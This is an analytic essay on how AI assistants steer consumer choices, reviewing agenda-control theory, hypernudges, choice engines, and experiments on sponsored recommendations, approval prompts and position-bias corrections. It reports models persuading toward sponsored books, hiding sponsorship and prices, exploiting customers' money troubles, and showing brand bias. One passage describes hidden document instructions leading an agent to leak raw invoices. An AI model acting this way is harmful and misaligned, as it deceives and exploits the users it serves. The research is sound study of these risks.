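The political economists Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled a similar problem in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a public budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law. The voters know what they want and vote for whichever of the two they prefer, while the official wants the largest budget that will pass.

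Suppose the deciding voter's ideal budget is $10 million, and this voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The largest budget that the official can get approved then depends on the fallback:

| Fallback if voters reject the proposal | Largest budget the voter will accept |
|---|---|
| $8 million | $12 million |
| $4 million | $16 million |
| Nothing | $20 million |

The worse the fallback is for voters, the more spending the official can get them to approve. If the fallback is $10 million or more, the official can't get anything larger approved. Voters can therefore be better off if the official may raise some taxes without asking them. That guarantees some spending even if they vote no, so the official can no longer threaten them with no schools at all.

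Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the theory in Oregon, where a school district's fallback depended on a figure based on its 1916 spending and raised by 6% a year. Fallbacks therefore varied widely between districts for reasons that current officials couldn't control. The same year, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reported that it seems possible in some circumstances to control a group's decision through the agenda alone, though nobody yet knew how common those circumstances were.

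A shopper's fallback is whatever they could buy without the assistant. Unlike the voters, a shopper can choose something that isn't on the list, but has to find it first. An assistant therefore has less power over people who can easily search for themselves. If ordinary search gets worse, or people get out of practice with it, the assistant can steer them further even if its behavior doesn't change.

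### How it orders and describes the rest

People don't always compare the products on a shortlist correctly, and their judgment can depend on which products appear together. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows that an assistant can therefore leave some buyers worse off even when it ranks products accurately and favors no seller.

Their model has three products: A has the highest quality, B is in the middle and C has the lowest. A buyer who values quality at $\theta$ truly gains

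$$u_i = \theta q_i - p_i$$

from product $i$, where $q_i$ is its quality and $p_i$ is its price. But a buyer comparing two products pays most attention to whichever feature differs more in proportion. If that is price, the buyer gives quality only a fraction $\delta$ of its proper weight, and the product seems to be worth

$$\tilde{u}_i = \delta\theta q_i - p_i$$

The assistant knows each buyer's preferences and shows the two products with the highest true gain. The prices in this example are invented, and $\delta$ is 0.6. The store sells A and C, and the assistant can also find B elsewhere. Competition from B has pushed the price of A down from $100 to $90.

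| Options shown | Product | Value to buyer | Price | True gain | Gain as it seems to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | A | $200 | $100 | $100 | $20 |
| | C | $80 | $30 | $50 | $18 |
| With the assistant | A | $200 | $90 | $110 | $30 |
| | B | $160 | $64 | $96 | $32 |

Without the assistant, this buyer chooses A and gains $100. With it, the buyer switches to B and gains only $96, even though A is now cheaper and the assistant correctly ranked A first. The buyer switches because they will pay at most 60 cents for each extra dollar of quality. Choosing A over C cost $70 for $120 of extra quality, or 58 cents per dollar. Choosing A over B costs $26 for $40 of extra quality, or 65 cents per dollar, which is above the limit.

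Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox. A worse second option could have prevented it. If the assistant had shown A beside C, with C now at $25, A would have seemed better, $30 to $23, and the buyer would have chosen A and gained $110. The two best products therefore don't always make the most helpful shortlist.

Despite these losses, buyers as a group gain from the assistant when the store sells A and C, wherever the model has a stable set of prices. The result is less certain when the store sells A and B and the assistant adds C. The maker of B has to charge everyone the same price, so it earns less from other buyers if it competes with C for thrifty ones. It may give up on the thrifty buyers instead, and then the prices of both A and B can rise.

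Letting an AI agent choose would avoid the paradox, because the agent would pick A. But the agent also gives quality its full weight, which can let sellers charge more for higher quality, so some buyers can still end up worse off. These results are theoretical and assume that the AI knows each buyer's preferences perfectly. Guo and colleagues have not tested whether, or how often, real shortlists cause such switches.

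### What it recommends, and what it does unless stopped

A recommendation can narrow the shortlist to one product. Guo and colleagues describe several services that also make the purchase. Amazon's Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites, asks customers to confirm the order first, and Meta's Muse also needs the user's approval.

An approval step resembles the school budget vote, because the user compares one proposal with the fallback of buying nothing or starting again. It protects the user from a purchase that is worse than buying nothing, but it does little to prevent the user from accepting a product worth 8 when one worth 10 was available, since the user never sees the better one.

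If the assistant buys the product unless the user objects, its choice becomes a default. Automated shopping lists and routine reorders can work this way. The user has to notice the purchase and act to stop it, and the inertia that kept many American employees in their default pension funds would make users more likely to accept whatever the assistant chose.

### Yeung's hypernudges

An assistant that remembers its users can also adapt each stage to the individual. The legal scholar Karen Yeung described this possibility in *'Hypernudge'* (2016), before the current generation of assistants existed. She compares a speed bump, a fixed nudge that slows every vehicle, including ambulances, with Google Maps. Google Maps suggests a route to one driver, and if the driver ignores it, calculates a new one from the car's position and current traffic.

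Yeung calls this personalized, continuously updated influence a hypernudge. It relies on three kinds of feedback. The system changes what a person sees in response to that person's behavior, sends data back to the choice architect for other uses, and adjusts the choices everyone is offered based on trends across the population. A company can influence millions of people at once by changing one algorithm, whereas a speed bump affects a car or two at a time.

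The usual legal answer is to tell people what a service does and ask for their consent, but Yeung argues that this isn't enough. By one estimate, reading every online privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year, and companies often can't say in advance how they will use the data. Even someone who knowingly agrees to share data hasn't agreed to be deceived. A clear enough notice might solve that problem, but Yeung doubts many people would read it.

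One reply is that choice architecture can't be avoided, since an assistant has to put some product first. Sunstein argues in *Nudging and Choice Architecture* that it is pointless to object to nudging in general, though people can reasonably object to particular nudges. But this doesn't answer Yeung's more specific complaint that powerful companies design these choices for their own benefit and few outsiders can see how.

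Another reply is that personalization can help people. In *AI, Behavioural Science, and Consumer Welfare*, Mills, Costa and Sunstein (2023) expect AI to detect biases that researchers have missed and to fit its help to the person and situation. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) write that personalization benefits consumers in many ways but can harm those who lack information or have behavioral biases, especially unsophisticated consumers. An assistant that knows a user's weaknesses could correct or exploit them.

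The strength of hypernudges is also unclear. Yeung calls them "extremely powerful" based on how they work, not on a measured effect. Nudges by American government teams changed behavior by only 1.4 percentage points on average, but they didn't adapt continuously to each person, so we can't infer the strength of hypernudges from them.

When a system constantly rearranges people's options, perhaps no human chose a particular arrangement. Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, argue that people are still responsible, and emphasize those who program such systems.

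### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein thinks personalized choice architecture could do a lot of good. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) describes "choice engines", which take information about a person's situation and preferences and return one or more recommendations. A choice engine for cars might ask how much someone drives and then show three models labeled Good, Better and Best.

The main argument for choice engines is that people differ, so treating everyone the same often helps the wrong people. Calorie labels, for example, seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same problem, and people in one large sample would have paid about $1 on average to avoid seeing them. A choice engine could give help only to those who need it.

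A choice engine could also correct for people's neglect of future costs. Sunstein cites a study of car buyers who valued a dollar of future fuel costs, after ordinary discounting, at only 16 to 39 cents. Suppose an efficient car costs $800 more but saves $2,000 in fuel after discounting. Such buyers would value the savings at $320 to $780 and turn the car down. A choice engine could compare the full costs and recommend the efficient car, while leaving the buyer free to choose the other one.

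Choice engines can be more or less paternalistic. One might only offer a menu, while another might ask "are you sure?" or require extra clicks before someone can choose a pension plan with high fees. The strictest would allow only the plan it rates best. Sunstein warns that an engine could serve its provider by enrolling workers in expensive plans, or have biases of its own. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) repeats the case for choice engines and calls legal safeguards necessary.

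Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, objects even to choice engines that work as intended. Its first argument, taken from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, is that people develop judgment by making choices and lose it by letting others choose for them. The essay cites an experiment in which high school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams taken without it. The experiment studied learning rather than shopping. The argument seems stronger for choices about careers or medical treatment than for choices about refrigerators, because few people want to become good at choosing refrigerators.

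The essay also asks who decides what counts as a bias. A choice engine is supposed to recommend what people would choose if they were well informed and unbiased, but somebody has to define that ideal person. *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?* (Sugden, 2021) makes the related criticism that Sunstein's approach depends on an idea of rationality that the economist Friedrich Hayek rejected. In the car example, a buyer who rejects the efficient car may be neglecting future costs or may just want a faster car, and an engine can't tell which from the purchase alone. Asking the buyer would help, but then the result depends on which questions the engine asks.

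The last objection is that people who get used to trusting a good engine are easier for a bad one to exploit. The logic of agenda control supports this, since people who no longer know how to shop for themselves have a worse fallback. Sunstein could answer that people who shop without an engine are also influenced, because the store has arranged its shelves. The practical question is then whether the engine or the store serves the buyer better, which depends on who runs each and how they make money.

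### From the seller to the model to the person

An assistant can steer people even if its provider earns no commission and wants only to help. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) describes cues such as "#1 Best Seller" and "Amazon's Choice" attached to items in the lists a model recommends from. Cues like these made agents more likely to buy a product in the shopping experiments. If the model is advising a person instead, the cue can move the product up the shortlist, and the model may describe it as "a reliable choice for most people".

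The person then reads a reply that the badge influenced, without seeing the badge. A shopper who reads "best seller" on a store's page knows the store has a reason to say so, and can discount it. In the assistant's reply, the badge's influence looks like the result of an impartial comparison. *CAVEAT* (2026) uses the term "commercial steering" for marketplace design that shifts a shopper's attention, trust or path to purchase toward what the platform or seller favors. A model can pass this steering on without the person or the assistant's provider knowing.

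How much of a cue's effect reaches the person depends on how closely people follow the model. Suppose an assistant always lists the same three products, and people buy the first one 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. If a badge raises a product's chance of being listed first by 25 percentage points, its sales rise by

$$25 \times (0.6 - 0.2) = 10 \text{ points}$$

People who think for themselves therefore weaken the seller's influence. If everyone bought the first product, the seller would shift their purchases by the full 25 points, as if they had delegated the choice.

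This protection disappears if the badge determines which products make the shortlist. A product that would have come third had a 20% chance of being bought. If a badged rival takes its place, that chance falls to almost nothing, however carefully people compare the three products on the shortlist.

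## What experiments show about people steered by AI

A model can steer people through its questions, its shortlist and its descriptions, but theory can't tell us how far people will follow. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this on 2,012 American e-book readers. Each reader browsed a catalog of 5,495 Kindle books and chose one, expecting to receive it afterward. (They got its price in cash instead, because of a problem that arose only after the experiment.)

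The software randomly chose a fifth of the books on display to be "sponsored", so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average. A reader unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that found five books per search and put the sponsored one first. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. For one group, it used only the books' original descriptions. For the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these groups had no further conditions, one also saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and for the last, the chatbot had to hide what it was doing.

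| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books each reader named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across readers. Readers who noticed no bias count as zero. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

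### Listing a book first and arguing for it

Replacing the search page with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first, but did not try to persuade, made no significant difference. Telling the chatbot to persuade then added 34 percentage points with the same layout and order, so the increase came from what the chatbot wrote.

Order may still matter elsewhere, since five books are quick to look through and the 26.8% for the chatbot whose only steering was to list sponsored books first is significantly above 20%. Leaving books out can in theory steer even a careful shopper, but the experiment didn't vary which books the chatbot left out. People often want a model to leave options out. In a pilot for *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), participants felt overwhelmed by six recommendations, so the researchers cut the list to four.

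Salvi and colleagues also examined how the chatbots persuaded. In the version without labels or concealment, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books. They linked sponsored books to the reader's own tastes 65 points more often, and wrote 67 more words about them. They added caveats about the other books 55 points more often, and gave them flat, cursory descriptions 42 points more often. Outright false claims were rare.

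The caveats and the cursory descriptions were the best predictors that a reader would choose a sponsored book. Praise didn't predict it, but nearly every sponsored book was praised, so any effect would have been hard to detect. The models also chose their tactics in each conversation, so readers who were already easier to persuade may have prompted more caveats. If the pattern is causal, a chatbot can sell a book mostly by making the alternatives sound dull, without saying anything false that the reader could catch.

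The effect of the warning and labels is uncertain. The share of readers who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with them, which could be chance, but a true reduction of about 12 points would also fit the data. The comparison is also between two studies run a couple of weeks apart. Even with the warning and labels, more than half of readers chose a sponsored book, which is a problem for rules that rely on disclosure.

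### The book or a dollar

After choosing a book, readers could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the five versions. Readers whom a chatbot had persuaded seemed to value their books about as much as other readers did. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuaded readers were genuinely convinced.

This result limits any claim that the persuasion harmed people. The sponsored book was one of the five closest matches to the chatbot's search, so many readers may have swapped one suitable novel for another.

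However, the dollar test is not very sensitive. Most readers preferred $1 to a book from a catalog with an average price of $7.40, and in a pilot almost everyone took $2. If a chatbot steers someone from a book they value at 90 cents to one they value at 40 cents, they take the dollar either way, so the test misses the loss. It also can't detect overpaying, because nobody paid for the books.

The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the group whose chatbot only listed sponsored books first. It hardly changed in the search group. Since about 35% had originally kept their books, a fall of 5 points amounts to about one in seven of them changing their minds. They may have judged the book more soberly,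 or they may have resented being tricked.

Harm is easier to establish when one option is clearly worse. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% of people would otherwise have chosen the inferior option, that increase would raise the share to between 56% and 67%.

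### What models do when a company asks

The chatbots in the bookshop were explicitly told to persuade. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with a gentler instruction. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt (the operator's instructions, which the customer doesn't see) suggested giving priority to certain sponsoring airlines. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

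Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Models recommended it 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poorer.

In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they left out the price 21% of the time on average and didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights. As in the bookshop, the models steered people mainly through emphasis and omission.

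*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. On average, the open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. The exact rates are sensitive to how the answers are judged, though. The researchers' first attempt produced a figure of 4.7% because the judging model ran out of space before it could give a verdict.

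Another test involved a user in financial distress and an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted these lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. In the flight test, when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the open models and to zero for the other two. The models could evidently compare the flights fairly, but often failed to do so when the user didn't specify a format.

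Jiang and colleagues tested a wider range of decisions, giving 15 models 540 everyday scenarios in areas such as housing, health and travel. In one, an airline customer must choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. The researchers first recorded what each model recommended without a commercial goal, then told it to get the customer to choose the other option. Any change in the recommendation therefore had to come from the instruction.

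Nine open models given the goal of steering customers toward the company's option did so in 54% of replies, compared with 14% without that goal. The three Gemini models did so in 87% to 91% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol never exceeded 2.1%, even when the instructions offered it points for success, so not every capable model complies.

Many of the models also used customers' troubles to push them toward the company's option. One told a customer who was short of money to take the smaller voucher, "considering how tight things are right now". Jiang and colleagues paired messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." They counted how often a reply used that sentence as a reason to take the company's option. Among the open models, the commercial goal raised this rate by 10.4 points more for customers with money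 trouble than for those without. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were slightly less likely to be treated this way than those who said they knew a lot.

A mild instruction doesn't affect every kind of steering. In Li's shopping simulation, the assistant still asked balanced questions in 39 of 40 cases after a hint that the platform would profit.

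### What models do without being asked

Models can also favor a company when no operator has told them to. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gave 660 prompts to 14 models from five companies, without any commercial instructions. Other language models judged the replies and found a dark pattern in 48% of conversations. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

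The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so the result doesn't mean that half of ordinary conversations contained one. All 14 models are also now old. Most of the six categories, such as pretending to be human, writing harmful content and changing a text's meaning while summarizing it, have little to do with choosing between options.

The most relevant category is brand bias, in which a model makes its own company or products look better than competitors. It appeared in 29% of the conversations designed to elicit it, with rates from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. Kran and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may not have been capable enough to show it. The judges weren't fully neutral, since the Gemini judge flagged less brand bias in Gemini models than the other judges did.

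### Who notices

Only 22% of the bookshop readers who met the persuading chatbot reported any bias, and only 15% did when it hid its intent. But most of those who noticed bias could say which books the chatbot had favored.

People are much better at spotting manipulation when asked to look for it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 regular chatbot users, aged 18 to 29, two replies to each of 11 requests, one with a dark pattern and one without. When asked whether either reply felt manipulative, participants spotted about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average.

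Unrequested product recommendations were among the easiest manipulations to spot. In one example, a user asked what color of light helps with sleep, and the chatbot added a list of lamps with prices. Of the 34 participants, 31 recognized this as manipulative. Only 17 said the same about excessive flattery, and 19 about needlessly long answers. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly weren't clearly better at spotting manipulation.

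People in the bookshop experiment had no neutral reply to compare against and, in most versions, no reason to be suspicious. They had also asked for recommendations, so it was normal for the chatbot to recommend books. The 31 out of 34 figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people would notice a biased shortlist while shopping. People who notice manipulation don't always resist it, either. Some of the participants Shi and colleagues interviewed accepted or even preferred a reply they had recognized as manipulative, because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining.

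### Suggested words

A writing assistant that suggests the next phrase also presents an option, which the writer can accept, change or ignore. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examined 1,291 writing sessions with an assistant whose suggestions expressed opinions. Writers spent less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the assistant's. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which slanted suggestions changed the opinions people wrote and the attitudes they held afterward.

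AI help can change how readers perceive a writer's opinions, even without a deliberate slant. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without AI. More than 11,000 readers then judged the writers without knowing which paragraphs involved AI. Writers seemed more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged when they used AI.

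The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about them. When the researchers reduced the distortions the writers objected to, users accepted the AI's text less often. As with the labels in the bookshop, knowing about an influence often didn't make people reject it. But the writers may have had a good reason if they thought the AI's version was better written.

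### Approving what an agent does

When an AI agent asks its user for permission, what the request says about the action can greatly affect the answer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to put the raw invoices in a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, and the request looks harmless.

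The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each. Half of the requests would have violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Approved unsafe requests | Approved safe requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
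| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, so the difference between them shows the effect of presentation alone. That difference was about 8 fewer unsafe approvals per hundred, which would be useful, but with only 20 people per prompt the true effect could be anywhere from 20 fewer to 4 more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

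Users might do better by setting rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another left the decisions to an AI reviewer. The third wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never".

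The people who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions, 20 points below those who checked everything and 14.5 points below the AI reviewer. They had picked "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions, and they then personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. It is unclear why they approved more than the people who checked every action, because the three systems differed in several ways.

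Approval prompts also cause problems outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports involving agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the consequences clear. These reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people don't file reports when prompts work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines more than trust, and the incident reports fit that explanation.

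### When a chatbot makes people less biased

A chatbot can also help people resist the way a choice is presented. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that began as the British government's nudge unit, tested this on 3,793 adults in the UK and US in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One group had no chatbot, and a second could consult one if they wished. A third had to send it at least one message before answering each question. A fourth had to do the same, but their chatbot encouraged them to reflect and didn't give answers. All the chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

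One question tested the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to stick with something because of money already spent. In it, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offered a better room for free. Some had paid a nonrefundable $300 and others only a $30 deposit. Without a chatbot, the larger payment raised the share who stayed with the hotel by 29 percentage points, compared with 16 points in the group that had to consult the ordinary chatbot. The optional and reflective chatbots did not significantly change the effect.

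In another question, a taxi driver had two routes to the airport, one that made drivers late 11% of the time and the other 15%. One bad trip on the better route raised the share of people choosing the worse one by 32 percentage points when they had no chatbot, but by only 10 points when they had to consult the ordinary chatbot.

The chatbot also greatly reduced anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it. Before guessing how many babies are born in the US each day, participants saw either 100 or 50,000 and knew the number was random. Seeing the larger number raised the median guess by about 24,000 without a chatbot and by 2,000 when participants had to use one. But the chatbot could have given people the answer (about 9,900), so this may not show that it improved their reasoning.

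The chatbot made one bias, the decoy effect, worse. Participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online subscription for $125. Half also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for $125. The decoy made participants who had to consult the chatbot more likely to choose the $125 bundle, but it had no effect on those without a chatbot.

BIT looked at the chatbot's advice for an explanation. Without the decoy, the chatbot could describe the expensive bundle as a pricing trick and push people toward the cheap subscription. With the decoy, it correctly warned that the print-only offer was there to make the bundle look good, but then recommended the bundle as the most logical choice. The decoy seems to have changed people's choices by changing the chatbot's advice.

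The results need some caution because many people dropped out. Of those without a chatbot, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to use the ordinary chatbot and 65% of those with the reflective one. The people who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI. The benefits also didn't last. When participants faced a new decoy and a new sunk cost without any chatbot, the four groups were about equally biased.

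## Safeguards for models that choose

The simplest safeguard is to ask the model the same question more than once, with the options in a different order each time. If a model picks product A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, the 40-point gap is the position effect, and the 60% average is a better measure of how much the model prefers A. The software running the agent can then choose the product with the higher average, regardless of where the store listed it.

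### Asking in several orders

Full permutation tests every order of the options, which takes two runs for two options, 24 for four and 40,320 for eight. Cyclic permutation needs only one run per option. It moves the first option to the end of the list before each new run, so each option appears once in every position.

Rotating the options fixes the question about the power failure, where the compressed copy of Qwen3-0.6B answered "A" every time. Khan and colleagues averaged each item's probability across the four rotations. Each item was option "A" once, so the copy's preference for "A" canceled out. The flashlights had the highest average, at 38%, and the next item had 24%.

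Across 1,200 multiple-choice questions, averaging four rotations of the options raised the uncompressed model's accuracy from 49% to 55%. It also made the answers more stable. Two single runs with the options in different orders disagreed 42% of the time. Disagreement fell to 19% when the averaged answer for a list was compared with the averaged answer for the same list reversed. Some disagreement may remain because rotation hardly changes which options are neighbors. B comes right after A in three of the four rotations.

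Four runs normally use four times the resources of one, but there are ways to reduce this. Khan and colleagues found that storing each of the model's weights in 6 bits instead of 16 lost no accuracy. Each run then reads only 39% as much data, so running four orders reads about as much as 1.6 ordinary runs. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) had models process the question once and reuse that work for every order of the options, which reduced the text to be processed by up to 54%. This helps most when the question is long and the options are short. A shopping agent would save much less, because a shopping request is usually one line followed by pages of product details.

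Making a model's answers more stable can also make its wrong answers more stable. Ok and colleagues tested a method that presents the options in two orders, the original list and its reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities for each option. With this method, reordering changed the answer on about a third fewer questions, and accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points. But the share of questions that models answered with the same wrong option in every rotation of the options also rose, by 6.2 points. In about nine out of ten of these cases, that wrong option had already been the model's most common answer.

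All of these methods need the whole list of options at once. The agents in Magentic Marketplace usually accepted the first proposal to arrive, so they had no list to reorder. Their developers would have to make them wait for the other offers before using any of these methods.

### Subtracting a preference for a label

The researchers who moved every correct exam answer to the same letter also proposed a cheaper correction, called PriDe, which they published in 2024. It rotates the options on a small sample of questions to estimate how much the model favors each letter, whatever the option beside it. It then divides later answers by that preference:

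$$P_{\text{corrected}}(i) \propto \frac{P_{\text{observed}}(i)}{P_{\text{label}}(i)}$$

Suppose the sample shows that a model gives A 40% on average and B, C and D 20% each. On a new question, it gives A 40%, B 30%, and C and D 15% each. Dividing the new probabilities by the averages gives 1, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, which add up to 4. The corrected probabilities are 25% for A and 37.5% for B, so the answer changes from A to B. If the sample is 5% of the questions, the procedure takes only 15% more runs than asking each question once.

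PriDe fixes part of the problem. In tests by Ok and colleagues, moving the correct answer from a model's worst letter to its best raised accuracy by 16.7 points without PriDe and by 9.6 points with it. But reordering the options still changed the answers to about as many questions as before. PriDe spread the unstable answers more evenly over the letters without making them more stable. Using PriDe first and then combining the results from the original and reversed lists cut the gain to 5.3 points and also reduced the number of unstable answers.

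Guda and colleagues got a worse result with three small models, where PriDe nearly tripled how much an option's probability varied when the options were reordered. Such failures may happen because PriDe subtracts the same preference from every question, while a model's real preference may depend on the question. PriDe also needs the model's probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models.

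Another way to stop a model from relying on the labels and order of options is to remove the labels and shuffle the options, but this can sharply reduce accuracy. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, tested this with Claude 3 Haiku on a broad set of exam questions. Its accuracy was 67.6% normally, 67.1% without labels, 64.6% with shuffled options and 23.8% with both changes. The researchers take this drop as a sign that the model could no longer rely on shortcuts. But guessing among four options would score 25%, so the combination may have made the task, or its scoring, unworkable.

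### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer whatever order the options appear in, so that it needs only one run per question in use. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. They showed the model each four-option question in five orders, the four rotations and one reversal. Each answer gained a point if it was correct and lost one if it was wrong, then gained or lost another depending on whether it matched the most common choice across all five orders. Training compared each answer's reward with the average for all five orders, so the model couldn't do well by learning to answer correctly in only one order.

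For questions with two options, they used both orders and rewarded agreement between them. The table shows how often three models made the same choice in both orders on MT-Bench, where a model judges which of two answers is better:

| Model | Before training | Same training without the consistency parts | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2% | 80.6% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.3% | 82.5% | 86.4% |
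| Qwen3 32B | 83.4% | 90.6% | 91.6% |

Most of the improvement came from training the models to judge correctly. The parts designed for consistency added 7 points for the weakest model and only 1 for the strongest.

The training also left some large position effects. On JudgeBench, a harder set of comparisons, the trained Llama model made the same choice 79% of the time when only the labels changed, but 45.5% of the time when only the order changed, below the 50% expected from random choices.

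Guda and colleagues used a method that doesn't need correct answers. This suits shopping better, since few purchases have a single right answer. They penalized a model whenever reordering the options changed an option's probability. A model could avoid that penalty by giving every option the same probability, so they also penalized indecision. The training cut the variation between orders by an average of 58%, and most of the benefit carried over to other sets of questions. But a Llama model trained on one set became an average of 8.5% less accurate on the others. Both teams used exam questions or comparisons of written answers, so we don't know how well either kind of training would work on a page of products.

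### Badges move with their products

Reordering corrects for position because a product's place on the page is unrelated to the product itself, but it can't correct for a badge that moves with the product. Suppose a badge raises the model's chance of picking product A from 80% to 95% when A is first, and from 40% to 65% when it is second. The average across the two orders rises from 60% to 80%, and the increase would be mistaken for part of the model's real preference. The gap between the two orders also shrinks from 40 points to 30, so a test of position effects alone would make the model look less biased.

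The most direct remedy is to delete the badge before the agent reads the page. When Cherep and colleagues prepared their shopping experiment, they used a small language model to screen out products whose titles contained phrases such as "top-rated". They did this to keep the experiment clean and didn't test it as a defense, but software that sits between an agent and a store could delete such phrases in a similar way.

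It is hard to decide what to delete. One sentence Cherep and colleagues added to product pages said that buyers couldn't return the item. A filter that removes sales talk should keep that sentence, and probably the one about free shipping. An endorsement from a site that tests products is useful too. A strict filter discards all of this, but sellers can get past a lenient one by rewording their claims.

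A gentler safeguard is to have a program paraphrase every description in the same plain style, which removes the enthusiasm but keeps the facts. The program can also present the same figure the same way for every product, so that one seller can't report how many buyers keep its headphones while another reports how many return them. Similarly, Zhang, Cui and colleagues made models' advice more consistent by stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure, which worked better than telling the models to ignore the framing.

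Paraphrasing can leave a claim intact, though. "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" is still a popularity claim when reworded in plain prose. Deleting all the text wouldn't make a model impartial either. When Blankenstein and colleagues replaced the names, descriptions and parameter descriptions of competing software tools with random text, models still favored some tools over others.

### Checking claims and fixing the criteria

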